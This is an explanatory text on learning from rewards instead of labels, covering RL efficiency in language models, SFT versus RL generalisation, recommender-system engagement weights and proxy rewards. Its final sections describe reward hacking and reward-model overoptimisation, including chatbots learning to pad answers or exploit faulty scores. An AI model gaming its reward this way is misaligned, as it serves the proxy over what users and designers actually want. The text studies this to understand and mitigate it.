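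In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) show that K, the total number of labels, can overstate how many extra examples a learner needs when it gets verdicts instead of correct answers. The number depends on how many alternative labels the rules in the class leave open for one input once the labels of the others are known. Their algorithm, ListCascade, starts by guessing among all K labels and learns to predict a list about half as long that should still contain the right one. It then guesses only within that list, and repeats the process until one label remains. If the rules leave only two or three plausible labels for each image, the learner needs few extra examples, even if there are thousands of labels in total.

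### Bits per token in a language model

A language model learning to imitate text gets a label for every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each label carries up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text. A model learning from scores may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets one right-or-wrong verdict, which carries at most 1 bit. That is at most about 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than a label carries late in imitation training. For long software tasks that take a million tokens, Ord puts the ratio at around a million.

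These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that a model may learn only part of the information it receives, and that many of the bits in internet text are nearly worthless, such as those that record the exact wording of a hasty comment. But whether an attempt succeeded almost always matters to the task, and a score that gives partial credit can carry more than 1 bit.

The practical results are hard to reconcile with the ceilings. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that its author at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, and so found the growing success of reinforcement learning in language models mysterious. The model's ability when reinforcement learning begins probably explains part of this success. A model that solves a problem half the time gets a full bit from each verdict, while one that solves it once in a million attempts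 gets about 0.00002 bits. Training a model to imitate text beforehand raises its success rate on many problems, and developers can then choose problems of suitable difficulty.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to argue that developers need about 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

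### Labels and scores on unfamiliar tasks

Counting bits does not measure how well the learning carries over to new tasks. Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods on this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They first used supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

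One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate city streets from written instructions. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". In further tests, Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same but changed the city or the colour of the suits.

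| Task | Change in the test | Start | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | Card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | Directions (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | Directions (accuracy per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, as images | Colour of suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
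| Navigation, with images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered every one below the starting model's, so the supervised model had lost abilities. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because every training label used a compass direction. A model that keeps answering in compass directions will fail almost every step of a test that requires "left" or "right".

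The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. With the new card values, the copy trained with reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the time. It also got more than a score, because a checking program returned a text message after each attempt and let the model try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points on the new card values, compared with 5.99 points for ten checks. Much of the advantage in the card game therefore depended on repeated attempts, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of replacing labels with scores.

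Reinforcement learning also needed the supervised stage. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model on the card game, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported that its R1 work did not need supervised fine-tuning, and Chu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the different starting models. But reinforcement learning could not restore performance on unfamiliar rules in a copy of the model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

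*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. If better examples narrow the gap, part of the gap Chu and colleagues measured came from their particular labels.

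Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models narrower. He points out that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually got in the way of learning another, and that its superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses. This need not contradict Chu and colleagues' result, because they tested variants of the task they had trained on, while Ord is concerned with unrelated skills. A model could get better at navigating in new cities without getting any better at history.

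The model's starting point also affects how much it forgets. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already produces, so in a language model it mostly changes how often existing kinds of response appear. Supervised learning can train the model to produce text it would almost never have written. This difference may help explain why the copy that Chu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning kept its earlier abilities, though their experiment did not test that explanation.

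### Why designers pay the price

Designers often choose scores because judging an answer is easier than supplying one. Hanneke and colleagues note that a person can say whether a picture shows a horse much faster than they can pick the right label from a long list. If picking from 1,000 categories takes a minute and a yes-or-no answer takes a second, one label takes as long as 60 yes-or-no answers. Yes-or-no answers therefore save time if the learner has narrowed the picture down to five candidates and needs at most four answers, but not if it has no idea and needs about 500. The saving is larger for a computer program, which may take an engineer a day to write and a machine a few seconds to test.

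Scores also allow a learner to outperform the people who taught it. Supervised learning can do somewhat better than any single teacher, because random errors cancel out over many examples, but its loss function penalises every departure from the label, even an improvement. Scores don't impose this limit, and Ord writes that DeepMind's Atari and Go agents passed the human range without even a kink in the learning curve. This is an advantage only if the score is sound, because a learner can also become better than any person at exploiting a faulty score.

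Finally, a learner that trains on its own attempts encounters its own mistakes during training. If a model gets each of 400 steps in a solution right 99.9% of the time, about a third of its solutions will contain a slip. A model trained only on flawless worked solutions has never seen how to recover from one, like the driving program with its wheels over the edge of the road. Reinforcement learning trains the model on these flawed attempts too, and rewards it when it notices the slip, corrects it and reaches the right answer. If the score depends only on the last line, the model earns the same reward when a second slip cancels the first.

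## Where do the rewards in a consumer product come from?

Nobody can supply the correct answer for which post a person should see next, whereas a mathematics problem has a solution and a program has tests. Facebook (2021) reported that it had an average of more than 1,000 posts to score per person per day, for more than 2 billion people. That is over two trillion person-post pairs a day, far too many for editors to label.

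Editors wouldn't know the correct answers anyway, because the best post differs from one person to the next, and for the same person between a Monday commute and a Saturday evening. Asking users wouldn't work much better. Judging 1,000 posts a day at five seconds each would take a user about 83 minutes, and by then the user would have seen every post, so there would be no reason to rank them.

A company can observe only how people respond to the posts it shows them, which is bandit feedback. Unlike chess, a feed has no rules that define a win, so its designers have to invent the reward by deciding which responses count as good and how much each is worth.

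### Cobot, an agent that users could reward

One early experiment let users give the reward themselves. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where people typed to talk and to act out gestures. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. It could already answer questions and report statistics on who talked to whom. In May 2000 the researchers let it take actions without being prompted.

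Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces an opinion or complaint and everyone who shares it joins in.

Any user could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to each other, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker rewards and punishments. It attributed all feedback to whichever of the nine actions it had taken most recently, so a user who meant to reward one of its ordinary replies trained the wrong behaviour. Cobot used a form of policy gradient to learn a separate policy for each user, and acted on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room.

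Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and recorded 3,171 feedback events from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports fewer than 700 training examples a month.

Cobot learned what some people liked even though its average reward fell, where a rising average is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning. One of these people, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly preferred roll calls. The policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S gave feedback 69 times and preferred comments on the room. The policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had picked actions at random. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards User M's tastes when User M came in, and went back to a more even mix when User M left.

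Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the falling reward. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so something that amused them at first could later irritate them. Users also stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished. Users M and S both gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot was doing more of what they had rewarded. The combined total of rewards and punishments fell too, so a wave of punishments can't explain the decline. But the totals don't distinguish contented users from bored ones, since both give less feedback.

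This makes silence hard to score. Suppose a learner counts no response as 0 and subtracts its average reward as a baseline. If an action has averaged a reward of 0.2 and a satisfied user types nothing, the result is −0.2, and the action becomes less likely even though it was right. The learner could ignore silent trials, but then it would learn only from occasions when somebody felt strongly enough to type a command.

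Boredom causes a different problem, because it makes the reward for an action depend on how often people have already seen it. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had just been several. Cobot could learn this because its description of the current state included recent roll calls. Without that record, it would have averaged the rewards for the first roll call of the evening and the fifth.

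Much of the feedback also came from a few people. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. User M supplied 19% of it. If Cobot had pooled everyone's feedback into one policy, one enthusiastic user could have caused frequent roll calls for the whole room. Isbell and colleagues kept the policies separate partly because they expected some users to behave like this. Separate policies limited User M's influence but gave Cobot no information about everyone else, and its policies for most users stayed close to random.

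### From clicks to watch time and reactions

Large platforms have mostly avoided Cobot's shortage of feedback by using things people already do, such as clicking. Clicking takes no extra effort, and both contented and annoyed users do it.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used clicks to choose the featured story on Yahoo's front page. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For each article their algorithm, LinUCB, estimated the chance that this particular user would click, and added a bonus that was larger when it had little data on such users and articles:

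score = estimated chance of a click + bonus for uncertainty

LinUCB then showed the article with the highest score. The score included a bonus for articles that few similar readers had seen, so that the system would explore them even if their estimated click rates were mediocre. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of visits in which Yahoo had picked articles at random. They kept only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the same article, because only those showed how the reader responded to its choice. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that treated all readers alike.

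YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time in 2012. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. Their ranking model still learned from a click or no click as its label, but it weighted each click by how long the user then watched. The odds that such a model learns are roughly

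total watch time / number of showings without a click

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading title and gets 100 clicks, each followed by half a minute of watching. The other gets 40 clicks, each followed by five minutes of watching. The first has the higher click rate, 10% to 4%. The weighted measure divides the total minutes watched by the number of showings without a click, which gives 50/900, or 0.06, for the first video and 200/960, or 0.21, for the second. These are close to the true averages of 0.05 and 0.20 minutes watched per showing, so supervised learning here produces an estimate of a reward.

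YouTube later trained a recommender directly by reinforcement learning, as Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. The recommender chose among millions of videos. It used Williams's rule, with a reward of zero for a recommended video that the user didn't click. It learned from logs that older policies had produced, so Chen and colleagues used probability weights to correct for those policies' choices.

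They also had to account for YouTube showing several recommendations at once. If a page has K places and the policy fills each by an independent draw, a video with probability π appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. They multiplied each update by the slope of this function, K(1 − π)^(K−1). With 16 places, the update is multiplied by about 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.001, but by only 0.08 for one with a probability of 0.3. The second video is already almost certain to appear, so raising its probability would make little difference.

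Facebook's history shows how much the reward depends on the weights. Drawing on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By September 2020 it had cut the angry face's weight to zero.

Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a file in that release gave a like half the weight of a retweet, a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

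### How feeds combine the signals now

Twitter, now called X, still ranks posts in this general way. X describes the final score in its For You feed as a weighted combination of engagements predicted by a single large model, which is based on the same design as its Grok chatbot. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model predicted 15 kinds of response in January 2026, including likes, replies and time spent on a post, as well as blocks, mutes and reports. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the published code offered little useful insight into how X works.

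A much larger release in August 2026 included the parameters that weight the signals, as reported by Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X kept back the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions and gives these weights among others:

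| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's separate reading of the code, gives about the same values for replies and copied links.

For each request, X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, predicts the user's responses to each, multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, since some of the 50 fail later checks. Meta publishes less detail but describes similar steps. In *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model narrows the short videos to between 10 and 100, other models make predictions about them, and the system ranks them by a relevance score. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, also describes several models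 working together and says they change frequently.

### Two posts and three weights

Suppose a feed has two candidates for the top place. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph and post B is the opening of a political argument. The feed's models predict that this user has a 20% chance of liking A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. For B, the chances are 5%, 5% and 0.1%. With X's weights for these three responses, the scores are

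A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.127

B: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.001 = 0.041

The holiday photograph comes first. Now suppose that the company wants more conversation, and doubles the weight of a reply from 5 to 10:

A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.177

B: 0.5 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.001 = 0.291

The political argument now comes first, although the user, the posts and the predictions haven't changed. The order reverses at a reply weight of about 7.1, and whether the weight should be above or below that can't be determined by measuring the user.

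*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will respond in a certain way, not the number of people who already have. Social media users misread the weight of −234 for a report as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes, because a like has a weight of 0.5. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. In the example, A's chance of a report lowers its score by 0.023, as much as a 4.7% chance of a like would raise it.

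The large weight on reports does magnify prediction errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by a tenth of a percentage point, the post's score falls by 0.234, more than A's whole score under either set of weights. The same error in the chance of a like changes the score by only 0.0005.

X also uses its weights to favour particular relationships. For original posts between people who follow each other, it adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20. The higher the model's predicted chance of a reply, the more such a post gains from this increase.

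### Supervised in training, evaluative in effect

Supervised learning can produce all the predictions in this example. If the feed showed post B and the user replied, the correct label for the reply model is "yes", whatever the model predicted. But the log has no correct label for the order of the posts, because it doesn't record what would have happened with A on top.

The weights fill that gap by acting as rewards. Suppose the designers gave the feed a reward of 0.5 for every like, 5 for every reply and −234 for every report. The expected reward from showing a post would then equal its weighted sum. This is the method from section 1 of fitting a function to rewards and looking for its peak.

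People's responses change the feed much as rewards change a policy, even if the system uses no policy gradient updates. If users reply to political arguments, the model predicts more replies to similar posts, so those posts move up and more people see them.

A feed that always shows the posts with the highest predictions can overlook better ones, as the "greedy" learner did. To address this for small accounts, X's code can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to about the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The code also contains a bandit method for choosing which post to try, but it is off by default.

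X also lowers some posts' scores after computing the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific author doesn't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The designers chose these figures, like the weights, based on their view of a good feed.

Designers can't look up the right weights either. They usually try a new setting on a random share of users and compare the results with everyone else's, for example on time spent or return visits. This gives one score for a whole version of the feed. X appears to adjust its weights every few weeks. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of the code by a user named Mick, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −47.52 in late September.

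### Position and accidental clicks

A click depends on whether the user saw the item at all. A simple model separates the two:

chance of a click = chance of seeing the item × chance of a click once seen

Suppose 90% of users see the top post and 5% of those click on it, while 20% see the tenth post and 15% of those click. The logged click rates are 4.5% and 3%, so the top post looks better, although users who see the tenth post are three times as likely to click on it. A model trained on these rates keeps the top post at the top, where it collects still more clicks.

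People also trust the order of search results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, studied students using Google and sometimes swapped the first two results. The students still clicked more often on whichever result was on top.

A designer can correct for position by dividing each item's click rate by the chance that a user sees the item, which recovers the 5% and the 15%. This is inverse propensity scoring again, and it requires good estimates of those chances. The cleanest way to estimate them is to swap the positions of some items at random, although some users will then see a slightly worse page.

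Accidental clicks are a smaller problem if they are spread evenly across posts. If users click by accident on 1% of all showings, posts with true click rates of 3% and 2% have measured rates of about 4% and 3%, and their order is unchanged. But the spread is uneven if a large picture or an awkwardly placed button attracts more accidental clicks to some posts. Companies can ignore clicks that the user reverses within a few seconds, but this also discards the click of someone who wanted a football score, found it at once and left.

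### Watch time and reactions

Using watch time as the reward filters out many accidental clicks and removes much of the advantage of misleading titles, but it favours longer videos. A ten-minute video that people leave after three minutes on average earns three times as much watch time per view as a one-minute video that everybody finishes. Ranking by the share of each video watched favours shorter videos instead, because the long video scores 30% and the short one 100%.

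Neither measure records why somebody kept watching. The person may have been learning to fix a tap or bored on a train. Watch time also includes videos that play automatically in an empty room.

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that better predicts how long someone will spend on a post, and another that looks for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim or a drawn-out story can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. X has not disclosed how much the new predictions count relative to likes and replies.

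Reactions take more effort than watching, but they can be ambiguous. A reply that thanks the author and a reply that calls the post a lie both count as replies. As in LambdaMOO, many people read with interest and leave no reaction. Meta now supplements likes and watch time with surveys because it found that those two measures failed to capture what people wanted to see, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

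### Accepted code

For a code assistant, the counterpart of a click is the programmer accepting a suggestion. People sometimes accept a suggestion to look at it properly, or because editing it is quicker than typing from scratch, and then delete most of it. Acceptance may therefore not be a much stronger signal than a click, even though the programmer is at work and has read at least some of the code.

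GitHub originally designed its Copilot assistant to get the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on this rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. In an invented example, one model suggests 10 characters at a time, and programmers accept 40% of its suggestions and keep them whole. Another suggests 120 characters at a time, and programmers accept 25% but delete half of what they accept. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but over 100 suggestions it contributes 400 characters to the finished code, while the second contributes 1,500.

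GitHub therefore began to measure how many characters programmers accept and keep, along with acceptance and other signals. It says that programmers keep 20% more characters from its newer model and that the acceptance rate is 12% higher. Cursor's simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion has the same weakness as GitHub's original measure, because it is given before anyone knows whether the programmer will keep the code.

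Counting characters has weaknesses too. A wordy solution scores higher than a concise one that does the same job, and buggy code still adds to the score if the programmer doesn't notice the bug. GitHub also runs the code against tests, has a separate language model judge its quality, and asks its own developers to compare models in their daily work.

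## Why is the reward only a proxy, and what happens when it is maximised?

A company that runs a feed or a code assistant wants to keep people using the product for years, earn revenue, and avoid scandals and lawsuits. It can't observe how a single action affects any of these goals, so it rewards the system for something it can count, such as replies or accepted characters, which it doesn't value in themselves.

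Suppose 90% of a feed's users stay for another year, and seeing a certain kind of post once lowers that figure by 0.001 percentage points. Showing users a thousand such posts would lose the company about one user in a hundred. But an experiment that could reliably detect the effect of one post would need about 14 billion users in each of two groups and take a year. Advertising revenue arrives sooner, but a post that gets a click today may help drive the user away months later. Effects on reputation and legal exposure are even harder to measure. A lawsuit may come years after the posts that led to it and have many other causes, and the company's logs don't record a user telling a friend that the app wastes her evenings.

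*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes an imaginary content feed with four aims. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of engagement and the diversity of content are harder, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a reward to someone drafting a contract, who would find it impossible or too expensive to list everything that matters. It concludes that designers should expect a permanent gap between the reward and what they want, and plan for it. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same parallel.

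### From aim to reward

A feed's designers start with an aim, such as long-term use, and choose a metric they hope rises and falls with it, such as replies. They then train a model to predict replies, because the feed has to score posts before the user sees them. Similarly, a chatbot's developers use a labeler's choice between two answers as a stand-in for the user's interests, then train a reward model to predict that choice.

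Each step adds its own errors. Some replies are quarrels, and even a perfect record of what people do may differ from what they would want on reflection. A labeler may prefer an answer that only looks right to one that is right. The reward model is trained on a limited number of choices and has to extrapolate to the rest. These errors compound. If replies have a correlation of 0.7 with lasting use, predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with replies, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, then the predictions have a correlation of only 0.49 with lasting use and account for about a quarter of its variation.

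Automatic checks shorten this chain but don't remove it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checks on mathematics problems usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer.

### Predicting and maximising

A faulty measure does more damage when a system maximises it than when somebody only uses it to predict. Suppose a model scores 1,000 posts and rates ten of them far too highly, because they contain a kind of picture that attracted accidental clicks in its training data. The model is accurate on 99% of the posts, which may be good enough for forecasting, but a feed that shows the ten highest-scoring posts will show the ten that the model overrated.

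A policy gradient learner can make this worse because it trains on answers it generates itself. If a chatbot gets a high reward for a bad answer, it becomes more likely to give similar answers, and so runs into the same fault more often. It also moves away from the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the chatbot will then keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

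Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, so designers can't judge a reward model by its accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models to check whether more accurate reward models led to better language models. Even with improved measures of accuracy, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

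### Value plus error

Gao and colleagues use a simple model to show how much of a high score is real. Each item has a value and gets a score equal to its value plus an independent error. Values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0. Then

expected value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. Items with high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be overrated, and choosing the highest scorer selects for both.

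Under these assumptions, maximising the score is disappointing but not harmful, since an item that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4. This can change when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose values and ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but the scoring goes wrong for one item in 1,000, and the error then has a standard deviation of 100.

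| Score | Expected value with normal errors only | Expected value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.001 |

Without a fault in its scoring, an item would need an extraordinary combination of value and ordinary error to score 8. Almost every item with that score therefore has a faulty score, and items with faulty scores are no better than average. The best items to choose are those that score around 6, because above that, higher scores tend to indicate lower value.

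The fault does more harm when the system searches through more items. Among 100 items, there is about a 5% chance that a scoring fault has pushed at least one above 8. Among 10,000 items, the chance is 99%. A scoring rule can therefore work well in a small trial and fail when a more powerful system uses it to search more widely.

### Objectives that leave something out

The errors discussed so far have been random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the reward omits something people care about. In their imaginary feed, the true utility is the sum of four aims (revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being). Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

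To see what follows, suppose the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no aim can fall below zero:

| | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, maximising the reward makes the feed slightly worse for diversity and well-being but much better for revenue and engagement quality, and everyone gains. Later, small further gains in revenue and engagement quality come with large losses in diversity and well-being. The reward rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it when to stop.

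Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that maximising an incomplete reward will eventually push utility below any level, however low, as long as at least one omitted aim can fall far enough. This holds whatever method the system uses. The result requires that the aims compete for limited resources, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the second condition. In the example above, the damage stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem doesn't give the point at which losses begin, so an incomplete reward may do good for a long time before then.

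They also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to have the system keep every omitted aim at its current level, so that any gain in reward is also a gain in utility. This is hard when nobody has a full list of the omitted aims. The second is for the designers to replace the reward frequently, each time rewarding the aims that matter most at that moment. Utility then keeps rising, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. X's adjustments to its weights every few weeks look a little like this. But the proof assumes that the designers know how much each aim currently matters, including those they can't measure.

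### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

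Safe proxies almost disappear once the system can choose at random. Suppose three posts have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0 and 0. It blurs the difference between the last two but never puts a worse post above a better one. Now compare two policies:

always show the second post: true value 2, proxy 0

show the first or the third with equal chance: true value 1.5, proxy 0.5

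The proxy prefers the worse policy. To rank every possible mixture of these posts correctly, a proxy would have to put the second post exactly two-thirds of the way from the third to the first, as the true values do. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates all policies the same. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help. Policy gradient learners choose actions at random, so the result covers them.

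A safe and useful proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, such as five versions of a feed that a company compares in an experiment, but the company still has to find it.

This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One tiny reversal between two policies that no learner would reach is enough to make a proxy hackable. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because it ranks a robot that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty below one that only washes up, even though no robot will learn to solve climate change by learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't imply that anything will go wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues gave in 2024. That definition covers only proxies that correlate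 with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable if maximising it leads to a worse result than the reference policy does. This is closer to what a company needs to know, which is whether training made its product worse.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then maximised the proxies' scores while tracking the gold score.

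They maximised the proxy score either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

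best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score, though adding labels made almost no difference until there were about 2,000. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In this experiment, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy.

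The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of value. With such errors, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall happened because the policy moved into kinds of text that the proxy had not learned to score accurately. Heavy-tailed errors would also produce a fall. They warn that their experiment covers only the last step of the chain, from labels to reward model. If human labelers choose answers that merely look right, that adds further error.

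Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in answer quality with this method, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

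Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the number of labels affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so a policy that relies on them can't expect to do better than the best of 2M answers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests optimising further as M grows, with K rising by about as much as log M, so ten times as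 many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the √(log M) rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted much better than a gain proportional to M or to √M. The evidence that it fits better than plain log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M 99.0%, and when they added noise to the labels, log M fitted slightly better. They did not test human preferences or train a policy, so the rule still needs checking in the setting where developers would use it.

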